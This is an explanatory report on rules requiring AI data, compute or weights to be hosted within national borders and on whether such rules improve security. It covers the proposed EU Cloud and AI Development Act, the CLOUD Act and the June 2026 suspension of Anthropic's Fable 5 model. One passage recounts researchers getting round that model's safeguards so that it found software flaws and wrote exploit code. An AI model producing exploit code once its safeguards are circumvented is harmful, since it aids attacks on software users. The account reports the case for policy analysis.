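# Rules that AI models, weights and compute be hosted within national borders, and what they do to security

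## What does a rule that AI must be hosted at home require?

AI localisation mandates, or hosting rules for short, are legal, licensing or procurement requirements that data, AI models or the computers that run them stay within a given territory. They extend older data localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain records, such as health or payment data, in the country. Some governments now want the same for the models that process those records and the data centres that run the models.

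Hosting rules are often part of sovereign AI, a government's effort to control the AI it depends on. A government can also pursue this goal by paying for a national language model or trying to build a chip industry. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the term's spread to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who told a Paris conference in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Huang had a commercial interest in the idea because Nvidia sells AI chips, and sovereign AI reportedly now brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of the company's revenue.

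Supporters and opponents of hosting rules both appeal to security, but they often have different rules in mind. A hosting rule can apply to patient files, data centres, encryption keys or where engineers live.

### One request, two countries

Suppose doctors at a hospital in country A use a model owned by a company in country B. A doctor pastes in a patient's notes and asks for discharge instructions, one of the tasks OpenAI lists for the version of ChatGPT it sells to hospitals.

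The model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. The company in B set these numbers through training, a long computation on many chips in which software adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training data. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks the model something. The hospital's software sends the notes over a network to a data centre, where chips combine them with the weights to produce an answer, which is sent back. The chips and data centres used for training and inference are called compute.

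A hospital, the data centre that runs its AI and the company that provides the AI can be in different countries. Using chips or models in another country over a network is called remote access, and it is an ordinary way to use AI. Anthropic's *Data residency* says that inference for its Claude models may by default run in any geography with available capacity.

Chips need a model's weights in memory to run it, so any data centre that runs a model for the hospital holds a copy of the weights. A thief gains nothing by stealing that copy if the model is open-weight, because anyone can already download it. But if the model is closed-weight, meaning its developer keeps the weights private, anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without the developer's permission.

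### What a rule can pin to a territory

A legislator in A who wants the hospital's AI "at home" has at least seven things to choose from.

| What stays in A | In the hospital's case | What can still happen abroad |
|---|---|---|
| User data | The saved notes and the model's saved replies | A foreign server reads the notes and then deletes them |
| Training runs | The computation that produced the model | Every later request |
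| Inference | The chips that answer the doctor | Training, billing, storage of old conversations |
| Stored weights | A copy of the model file | The daily running of the model |
| Logs | Records of who used the model and when | The processing of the request itself |
| Encryption keys | The codes that unlock the saved notes | Storage of the notes in scrambled form |
| Staff | The people with administrator access | The machines they administer |

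Companies already sell several of these separately. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists storage in ten regions but inference in only three: Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. A hospital in Tokyo can therefore store its conversations in Japan while the chips that process them are in another country. Even for a customer with both options, logins, request routing, logs without content and the extraction of text from uploaded PDFs may be handled outside the region. A scanned referral letter, for example, could be sent abroad to be converted to text, then returned to the region for the model to process.

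Anthropic has separate settings for where inference runs and where data is stored. On its own platform, data can be stored only in the United States, while inference can be limited to the United States or allowed to run anywhere. According to Microsoft's *Databricks Designated Services*, an administrator can let a data service process content in another region while the stored data stays where it is.

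Who holds the encryption keys and who runs the service can also vary independently of location. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft product that lets customers hold their keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw them at will, which leaves the data unreadable to Microsoft. They also describe Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon owns through German subsidiaries but only EU residents operate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it runs, counts keeping logs in the same jurisdiction as part of what it calls jurisdiction-bounded inference. OpenAI's version excludes some logs, so legislators who want them covered have to specify them in the rule.

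The sharpest distinction is between training and inference, because they need different hardware. Singh and Sengupta (2025) note in *Sovereign AI* that a government can seek sovereignty at either stage or both. In practice, governments often don't have that choice. A census of large public clouds by Oxford researchers, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 33 countries, nine of which had only hardware suited to inference. In those nine, a rule requiring training at home would prevent local customers of these clouds from training models at all, though they could still comply with a rule about inference.

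Requirements for local compute and local weights can't always be separated. If A requires inference on its soil, a working copy of the weights must be there too, even if the law doesn't mention weights, because the chips need them to run the model. A can, however, require a stored copy of the weights that nobody runs. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data or weights encrypted in memory and proves to a remote party what software is running. It is meant to make the working copy useless to the people in the building, although the copy is still there.

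The hospital would need a way to check that its rule had been obeyed. Anthropic reports the place of inference in a field returned with each answer, but the hospital would have to take the company's word for it. Ansari finds that commercial clouds have hardware that can prove where and how a computation ran, but that none of the four vendors he examined gives customers this proof at the point where they send requests. He rates jurisdiction-bounded inference as deployable today with a cooperative provider, but inadequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Unless it sent inspectors, A would be relying on the honesty of the company it regulates.

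### Location, ownership and chips

Suppose the company in B complies and moves the hospital's inference to a data centre outside A's capital. What has A gained control of? The census behind the 33-country figure offers a way to answer. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, split the vague idea of "compute sovereignty" into three levels:

1. how much AI compute stands on a country's territory;
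2. the nationality of the companies that own the data centres;
3. the nationality of the companies that supply the chips inside them.

A country can have data centres within its borders without owning them or making the chips they use. If compute sovereignty requires both a data centre at home and a domestic owner, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. This count may leave out a few countries, because the census covers nine large cloud companies with about 70% of the market and misses small local ones. Almost every country also depends on others for chips. Most of the hardware in the census is Nvidia's, and the vast majority of it is made in Taiwan.

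A location rule settles only the question of territory, partly for legal reasons. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies wherever they act (the nationality principle). Two states can therefore have claims that reach the same server. If a provider moves a server from its home state to another country, the host state gains a territorial claim, but the home state keeps its claim on the company. Lawyers call such power over conduct or data beyond a state's borders extraterritorial reach.

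In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked up who operates 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies run 18% of the projects, but these make up 48% of total investment value, and 56% of the value of projects with reported AI uses. Domestic operators account for 11% of total value. These numbers are rough because investment is used as a proxy for computing power, the data stop in 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Some of the unidentified operators may be American, which would raise the American share, while a full count of Chinese projects, which are underreported, would lower it. Even so, data centres built outside the United States are quite often run by American companies.

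Richardson and colleagues point out that a state can claim jurisdiction without having control. Whether it can get at the data or stop the machines depends on its means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. Country A, where the building is, can send police there, while country B, where the company has its head office, can put pressure on its management. The building's location does not determine which country prevails.

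Needing foreign chips makes a country depend on yet another government. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first domestic supercomputer because of US export controls on Nvidia's chips, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The three levels cover only compute, so they leave out dependence on the model itself. Singh and Sengupta observe that a localisation mandate leaves foreign cloud services and pre-trained models in place. Even if the hospital ran its requests on domestic chips in a state-owned data centre, the weights would still belong to a company in B that decides when to update or retire them.

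Whyman reports in *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* that many governments now insist on full operational control as well as local hosting, and in some cases on majority local ownership. These demands concern who owns and runs the data centre, and a country can make them with or without a rule about where the centre is located.

### Pulling AI in, holding it in

The rules described so far are inward rules, which require A's AI to be hosted at home. An outward rule restricts what can leave a country. B, for example, may forbid its companies to send advanced chips or model weights abroad, usually by requiring an export licence. Inward and outward rules tend to come from different governments with different worries. A fears depending on a supplier it cannot control, while B fears that something dangerous or valuable will end up in the wrong hands.

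The two kinds of rule can conflict. If country A allows its hospitals to use only models that run in A, and country B forbids a model's weights to leave B, the company cannot satisfy both rules, and the hospital has to use another model. A single rule can also be of both kinds. Section 77 of Australia's *My Health Records Act 2012*, which governs the national electronic health record, is headed "Requirement not to hold or take records outside Australia". This is an outward rule for the records. Although it was not written with chatbots in mind, it is also an inward rule for any AI service that wants to read them, because the model has to run in Australia.

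Section 77 is a legal ban on storing, processing or handling national record system information abroad, with fines of up to $630,000 for individuals and $3.15 million for companies, according to the law firm LegalVision's *Health Records Act*. A procurement condition is milder in form, because the state only sets terms for its own suppliers and a company that dislikes them can forgo the contract. Where the state is the biggest customer in the market, though, the condition may have nearly the same effect as a ban. Public purchasing is also a large part of the argument over the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act. In France, two ventures, one built on Google's cloud and the other on Microsoft's, have put French companies in charge of operations and are seeking SecNumCloud, the country's highest cloud security qualification.

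Under a voluntary residency option, the customer picks a region, often pays for it, and relies on a contract instead of a statute. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep inference for its newer models in the United States, and its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* advertises regional storage and inference in Europe, Canada and Asia through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hospital under a mandate would normally comply by using one of these options. They also show that some customers want local hosting even when no law requires it. The local service can be more limited. OpenAI's in-country inference for the United Arab Emirates covers two models and excludes image generation.

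### What counts as better or worse security

"Security" here covers three outcomes, and a hosting rule's effect on each has to be judged separately. Oversight means that public authorities can find out what an AI system is doing and make its operator change it. The basic argument that local hosting helps oversight, given in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, is that physical jurisdiction over compute lets a government enforce its standards. Weight security means keeping the weights from anyone the developer has not authorised to have them. The research institute RAND grades it from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker the developer could withstand. Proliferation control means limiting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more actors, whether through theft, sale, open release or the actors' own development.

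Weight security and proliferation control overlap because stolen weights spread a capability, so preventing theft helps with both. Open-weight models are an exception, since their weights are already public. A rule about where such a model runs can help with oversight, but there is no theft for it to prevent.

The hospital and its supplier, meanwhile, face four more concrete harms:

- A foreign government may read the patients' notes by way of its power over the provider.
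- The provider or its home state may cut the hospital off.
- Someone may steal the weights.
- A missile, a fire or a flood may destroy the data centre.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the power to observe everything that flows through a hub the "panopticon effect" and the power to shut somebody out of the hub the "chokepoint effect", as TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* recounts.

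A single rule can reduce one of these harms and make another worse. Requiring the hospital's inference to run in A keeps the service going if an undersea cable breaks, and puts the machines within reach of A's courts. It also creates one more site with a copy of the weights and its own guards, administrators and maintenance contractors, any of whom might be bribed or careless. A's patients get a more dependable service, but if a thief copies the weights in A, the loss falls on the company in B and, if the model is dangerous enough, on people in countries that had no say in the rule.

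The risk that the hospital's records will be destroyed depends on the rule's exact wording. Requiring a copy in country A adds a place from which to recover them, while requiring that they exist only in A rules out any backup abroad. In a war, the hospital and its only backup would then be within range of the same missiles.

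## Which governments have such rules, and what do they demand?

Governments wrote most of today's hosting rules for data, and the rules apply to AI only because a model has to read data to be useful. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a broader law, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would govern which cloud services public bodies in all 27 member states may buy. Companies normally sell access to large AI models as a cloud service, so the act would cover much of the AI that a ministry or a public hospital uses.

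### The four European levels

The act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) list the tests for each level, and a service must also pass the tests for every lower level.

For **level 1**, the company must be established in the Union but may have a foreign parent. Its infrastructure and the ministry's data, including metadata and telemetry (automatic reports from software on how it is running), must also stay in the Union unless the ministry explicitly asks otherwise. Outside contractors may give technical support from abroad if their work is traceable and secure. A company under foreign control must also guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. This could shut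 out Chinese-owned clouds even at the lowest level, because since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report such flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Level 1 has no test on the use of data for AI training. The company checks its own compliance, publishes a statement of conformity and sends it with the evidence to a national authority. Small and medium-sized firms can skip the authority's review.

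**Level 2** requires the people who run the service to be in the Union and all support to come from there, and the ministry can ask for screened staff with EU citizenship. An independent auditor paid by the company examines the evidence, and the result is reviewed every year. The service also needs a cybersecurity certificate of at least the "substantial" grade. The EU has no certification scheme for clouds yet, so national schemes are used instead. Data generated by using the service may not be used to train an AI system operated by a foreign state or company, which would include the American parent's next model.

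Level 2 still allows foreign ownership if the company can demonstrate legal, technical and organisational measures that prevent its home state from getting at the ministry's data or interrupting the service. The measures must also keep foreign sanctions from binding the service unless EU or national law accepts them. The auditor gets a full list of the software components, and the company needs a plan for replacing foreign ones if the vendor fails or a foreign government restricts them. A lot depends on what an auditor will accept as proof, because the Lisbon subsidiary can promise that the US government will never interfere, but its parent still has to obey American law.

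At **level 3** ownership itself becomes a test. No foreign state or company may control the provider or the subcontractors involved, so the American company is out unless the Commission has put the United States on a list of "associated" countries. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets six conditions for that list:

- an EU decision that the country protects personal data adequately;
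- no powers over the provider that conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data;
- no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions the EU doesn't recognise;
- no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology;
- a cloud market open to European companies;
- equivalent access for them to public contracts.

The United States would struggle to meet these requirements on a literal reading because of its sanctions laws and export controls, but the Commission would decide. Level 3 staff must be EU citizens, and those who handle classified information also need a security clearance.

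**Level 4** has no exception for associated countries. It requires a "high" cybersecurity certificate, and no foreign state or company may have effective control over the software, meaning the power to materially influence its development, maintenance and security fixes. If a model counts as a software component, the ministry could not use an American closed-weight model at level 4, even if a European company ran it on European servers. An open-weight model that a European company had downloaded and maintained would be more likely to qualify. The ministry can also no longer make exceptions for data that a risk assessment has marked as sensitive, which must stay in the Union.

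The annexes exclude the origin of hardware from the assessment. Servers must be located in Europe, but even at level 4 they and their chips can come from anywhere.

### Who would have to buy what

The levels would apply through public purchasing. Within a year of the act's entry into force, and every two years after that, each member state would carry out a risk assessment listing the public activities that use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order" in fields such as defence, policing, justice, energy and health. It would assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, based on how sensitive the data are and the consequences if a foreign state gained unlawful access to them or if the service stopped. Public bodies could then buy only services recognised at level 2 or above for these activities. For everything else they would need level 1, with only very narrow exceptions,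 according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

The rules for a public hospital in the EU might therefore depend on whether its government decides that the hospital's work contributes to public order. If so, the model that drafts its discharge instructions has to come through a service at level 2 or higher; otherwise, level 1 is enough. A private hospital could at first buy any service, because the proposal makes self-assessment voluntary for private operators in critical sectors. The Commission could later make the assessments and protective measures compulsory for them without a new law.

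The Commission could also set the level for an activity itself if it found that a member state had chosen an inappropriate one. A public body that had to change cloud providers would have at most 12 months to do so. Some bodies could keep their current provider for about two years after the act entered into force, because the purchasing rules would not apply for the first year.

The rules have exceptions that could matter a great deal for AI. A public body may buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one can do the job and no reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender within the past year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. A ministry that needed the best model could try the first exception if the developer sold that model only through unrecognised clouds. It would have to show that the models available through recognised services were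 not comparable, and that it hadn't written the tender so narrowly that only one product could win.

### The Commission's reasons and its critics

The European Commission points out that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign "hyperscalers", companies that run very large clouds, hold over 70%. It sees two dangers in this. Foreign laws with extraterritorial reach, of which the US CLOUD Act is the best known, can compel these companies to hand over data, and a decision made abroad could interrupt the service. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology policy, describes the second danger as a "kill switch", because whoever can order a supplier to stop can switch off the public services that depend on it. A recent example came in the same month as the proposal, when the US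 government forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models.

The market figures show that Europe depends on foreign clouds, but they don't show how likely a cut-off is or whether European replacements would be safer from ordinary hackers. The Commission's own quality-control body raised similar doubts. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) contains three successive verdicts on the economic case for the act, and the first two are negative. The board first found the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible" and wanted a better description of the risks of relying on foreign providers. It also asked for more analysis of unintended consequences for cybersecurity, particularly from the sovereignty and open-source requirements. In its second verdict, it still thought that the benefits appeared overestimated and that arbitrary assumptions seemed to drive the results. It approved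 the third version but asked for a fuller account of public bodies' migration costs.

Foreign suppliers object that the act shuts them out. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) calls the act discriminatory and warns that it could severely fragment the market. Peters was writing for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large American technology companies. The text of the act partly supports the charge of discrimination. At level 4 a foreign-controlled company fails however good its security is, and at level 3 it fails unless its home country is on the list. The Commission would answer that foreign control is itself the risk, because encryption and guards can't release a company from its own government's orders. That defence works only if European ownership removes the foreign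 state's leverage, and a European company that rents out American chips and runs American software is still quite vulnerable to American pressure.

A cloud that passes the tests in one member state would be recognised in all of them, which should be simpler than collecting separate national qualifications such as France's SecNumCloud. But each of the 27 governments would assess its own risks, so the same hospital software might need level 2 in one country and level 3 in the next. The Commission would publish a common method and could overrule assessments that differed sharply from the rest. How far the market would split is hard to judge, because it would depend on how often the Commission used that power.

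Other critics think the act would change too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) say about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1, because the public-order threshold keeps it out of the risk assessment. They fear the framework would then act as a ceiling, because it has no provision for a town council that wants stricter terms for its own data. Level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with large American cloud companies. They also find it odd that the act examines dependence on foreign software but not on the hardware it runs on.

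Warso and Irion also found a gap in the AI training rule. It covers data generated by using the service, but doesn't explicitly cover everything a customer puts in. A clinic's uploaded notes, for example, might not be covered, though the logs of who opened them plainly are. The rule also doesn't expressly restrict a provider from training on customer data inside the EU. Warso and Irion propose forbidding training on any of this data without the public body's explicit permission.

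The 70% is an estimate. Nobody has done the risk assessments yet, and the scrutiny board questioned how representative the Commission's assumptions were about the share of uses at each level. If the figure is roughly right, it also weakens the industry's complaint, because the bar on foreign ownership would apply to some part of the remaining 30%. American companies could still sell to most public bodies through European subsidiaries, provided they kept the servers and data in Europe, which the largest already offer to do.

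None of this is law yet, because Parliament and the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, still have to agree on a text. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed the act as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. The service found support among several EU organisations, while the complaints of discrimination came mostly from outside the EU. That month, members of Parliament were pressing for an act that gives Europe more control over essential technologies and helps its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

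Parliament's draft report has already provoked a dispute about how far the rules should extend. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the telecoms operators' association welcomes the draft's general direction but warns against making the requirements mandatory for private operators of critical services. The association's position paper (Connect Europe, 2026) points out that telecoms operators sell cloud services, including sovereign ones, and also use cloud and AI heavily to run their networks. They would therefore gain customers from stricter rules for public buyers, but their own costs could rise if private operators faced stricter rules too.

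### Rules already in force elsewhere

China has the broadest data rules of the countries compared here. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store within mainland China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extended the duty to any company that handles more than a set volume of personal information. Companies may have to pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad, although rules issued in March 2024 exempted many routine transfers. Licensing rules also restrict who can run the machines, so Chinese companies operate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud regions in mainland China.

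China regulates AI models mainly by requiring permission to offer them. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including foreign ones. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the authorities can have a non-compliant foreign service blocked. The measures don't require anyone to keep weights in China. The authorities are more likely to refuse to let a foreign developer's model in than to demand a copy of it.

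India's best-known rule is much narrower. In April 2018 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, told payment companies to store all their payment data only in India. It later clarified that they may process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. The rule therefore allows inference abroad, so a fraud-detection model in Virginia can examine a purchase in Mumbai. The bank enforced the storage requirement in 2021 by barring Mastercard, which had failed to comply, from taking on new Indian customers. It lifted the ban in 2022.

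The United Arab Emirates' 2019 federal law on information technology in health care forbids storing, processing or transferring health data abroad if the data relate to services provided in the country, with exceptions defined by the health ministry. Because the ban covers processing, a doctor in Dubai needs one of those exceptions to paste a patient's notes into a model running in another country. Otherwise, the model must run on chips inside the UAE. Gulf regulators have more recently relaxed some of their data residency rules.

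Indonesia has moved from requiring local data centres towards requiring that authorities have access to systems and data. A 2012 regulation required operators of electronic systems for public services to have a data centre in the country. Government Regulation 71 of 2019 replaced it. Now mainly public bodies have to manage, process and store their systems and data in Indonesia, with an exception when the storage technology isn't available there. Private operators may do this abroad as long as Indonesian authorities can supervise them and access their systems and data, though financial regulators can set their own terms.

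The United States has hosting rules of its own, although American companies complain about such rules abroad. The Defense Department's standard clause for cloud contracts requires contractors to keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas, unless the data are on the department's own premises or an official approves another location in writing. The tax authority's security guidelines require federal tax information to stay on systems in US territory, embassies or military installations. A foreign-owned company can do classified work only after it accepts limits on its owner's influence, much as a foreign-owned cloud would have to at Europe's level 2. These rules protect particular kinds of government work, whereas the EU proposal would set a minimum for nearly the whole public sector.

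| Government | Instrument | What has to stay at home | Does it reach compute or weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed in 2026) | Public bodies' cloud data and infrastructure; staff from level 2 | Compute, yes; weights only as a consequence |
| China | Cybersecurity Law (2017) and Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Personal and "important" data held by critical operators; personal data held by other large handlers | Mainly data; AI services face separate approval rules |
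| India | Reserve Bank directive on payment data (2018) | Stored payment data | No; brief processing abroad is allowed |
| United Arab Emirates | Federal law on technology in health care (2019) | Health data, including their processing | Compute, yes; weights only as a consequence |
| Indonesia | Government Regulation 71 (2019) | Public bodies' systems and data | Compute for public bodies; weights only as a consequence |
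| United States | Defense contract clause and tax-data guidelines | Defence data held by cloud contractors; federal tax information | Compute for tax data; weights only as a consequence |

### Does anyone demand the weights?

None of these six governments has a general rule that foreign developers must place closed weights on its territory, and none of the instruments in the table sets a separate localisation requirement for weights. However, six is a small sample, and a licence condition or an unpublished agreement could contain such a demand without it appearing in a statute.

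These rules can still bring weights into the country, because a model that has to run there needs a copy of its weights there. The European proposal would have this effect from level 1 upwards, unless the public body used its right to allow processing elsewhere. It is less clear whether the weights themselves would count as part of the service. The annexes define the "assets" that must be in the Union as hardware and software, including libraries and encryption material. EU law defines software as computer code, and a file of learned numbers does not clearly fit that definition.

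Training is even less restricted. The closest thing to a training requirement is in the annexes' list of evidence that auditors should ask for. To help prove that foreign companies are not training on the customer's data, the list includes records showing that a system's "build, test and release locations are in the EU". This probably refers to the software around the model, since the list is only indicative and the records are meant for a test about the customer's data. A strict auditor could still read it as requiring that the model be developed in Europe.

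All of these rules apply to whoever handles the data or sells the service, so a developer that doesn't want its weights in a particular country can stay out of that market.

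## Does local hosting stop a foreign government from reading data or cutting off a model?

The strongest argument for hosting rules is that the government of a provider's home country could read a hospital's data or cut off its model. People in the hospital's country didn't elect that government, and their courts can't overrule it. The hospital may never learn that its data has been read. If the model is cut off, a hospital that relies on it for discharge letters and drug checks can't quickly rebuild those processes. A contract offers little protection, because a company will usually obey its own government when the government's orders conflict with a customer's contract.

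American companies have already cut off foreign users to comply with US orders and sanctions. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after a US executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Both cases come from the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note on Europe's dependence on American AI. Guillou's case also suggests a weakness in the argument for hosting rules. He works in The Hague, and a server there would not have helped him, because American sanctions bind American companies wherever they do business.

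### What the CLOUD Act reaches

The CLOUD Act, the US law that worries European governments most, grew out of a drug investigation. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. It admitted that it could open them from computers in America but argued that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, had no force abroad. A district court held Microsoft in contempt, but an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress amended the 1986 law through the CLOUD Act in March 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

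The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, now requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Investigators got a new warrant for the Dublin emails, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

For almost two years, storing data in Ireland protected it from American warrants. The U.S. Department of Justice complained in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) that some providers refused to hand over data stored abroad even when the crime and the suspects were American. This is the best evidence that location can matter. But the protection lasted only until the United States, the provider's home state, abolished it, which it could do without Ireland's agreement.

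Control of the data now matters most, but the act doesn't define control, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out. A company that can open a file from its own offices plainly controls it, while one that sold the hospital software and can't log in probably doesn't. Buying from a European company doesn't fully protect the hospital either. If that company has an American subsidiary, investigators can serve the subsidiary with an order for any data it controls, including data held by its European parent, as Inside Privacy (2019) explains.

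The Justice Department defends the law as ordinary. More than 60 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which obliges them to have the same power over companies on their territory, and Ireland, France and Britain all claim it. The department adds that a US warrant requires a judge's approval, a specific crime and "probable cause" that the account contains evidence of it. This reasonably answers the fear that any official can browse the hospital's files, but it is less reassuring about espionage, because US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications under other laws. Even in criminal cases, the Congressional Research Service notes, the statute allows a lower standard than probable cause for some stored content if the government notifies the customer.

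A company can contest an order on narrow grounds. The CLOUD Act lets it ask a judge to cancel or change the order if it reasonably believes that the target is neither a "US person" nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. To grant the request, the judge must find that disclosure would break that law and, after weighing a list of factors, that the interests of justice favour the company. Without an agreement, the company has to rely on comity, an older doctrine of respect for other states' laws that courts and commentators have often called vague.

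A government that wants to give the company legal grounds to contest disclosure therefore needs a law against it, and preferably an agreement with the United States. A hosting rule doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself, though keeping the data in the country may make it easier to show that the local law applies.

Keeping the encryption keys from the provider does more than either to protect the hospital's archive. It works less well for inference, because ordinary chips must process the notes in readable form, and whoever runs the machines could in principle copy the notes then.

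### The suspension of June 2026

A cut-off is simpler to carry out than a search, and customers of the American company Anthropic experienced one in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The US government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

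Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer either one within a foreign country. The requirement extended to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, because US export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner in Boston as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according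 to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He relied partly on a power over emerging technologies, contained in a 2018 export law, that the department had never used.

Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order still allowed an American in Paris to use Fable 5 but barred a French engineer in Boston. It restricted access by nationality, whereas hosting rules rely on national borders. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

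Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected to the recall of a widely used commercial model over a narrow loophole, and its later tests found that several weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government published too little for outsiders to judge the danger. Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful about the authority, because someone who types a question into a chatbot never receives the model itself. One company sued on 23 June. These challenges didn't help customers during the suspension, because Anthropic wasn't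 going to keep the service running while the legal dispute continued.

America's allies got no special treatment. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026), which also lists NATO among the organisations that lost access to Mythos 5. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the affair showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Liberals in the European Parliament condemned the decision and called for faster investment in computing capacity (Renew Europe, 2026, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*). French politicians wanted more support for Mistral, the country's leading AI developer.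 Canadian leaders also worried that arbitrary American rules could cut off projects, according to *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted US organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks, tell the government about any malicious use it found and help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Noqta (2026) reports that Lutnick warned he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

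### Three places to keep the same model

Whether a hosting rule would have kept the hospital's service going that weekend depends on who was running the model, so it helps to compare the effect of the same order under three arrangements.

| Who runs the model, and where | If Washington demands the hospital's data | If Washington orders a stop |
|---|---|---|
| An American company, in the United States | The company can hand over whatever it stores | The service ends |
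| An American company, in Europe | The same, because the company still controls the data | The service ends |
| A European operator, in Europe, with its own usable copy of the weights | The American developer can hand over only what the operator sends it | Updates end, but the copy can keep running |

The American data centre is the easy case, since both the machines and the company are within Washington's reach.

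Moving the servers to Europe changes little. Anthropic's staff could still have shut Fable 5 down from California, and they would still have faced American penalties if they hadn't. In June the company suspended access to the model for all users in every region. It also became unavailable on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which advertise European hosting for Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to restore it there separately.

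The host state's police or courts could try to prevent the shutdown, but they might not have time. The letter arrived when it was 11:21 on a Friday night in Paris, and Anthropic switched the models off within hours. Even a government that seized the servers in time would need the passwords, the encryption keys and people who knew how to run the system. The French AI and Digital Council thinks hosting on French soil would not prevent a cut-off either, though it might give France leverage in negotiations with Washington.

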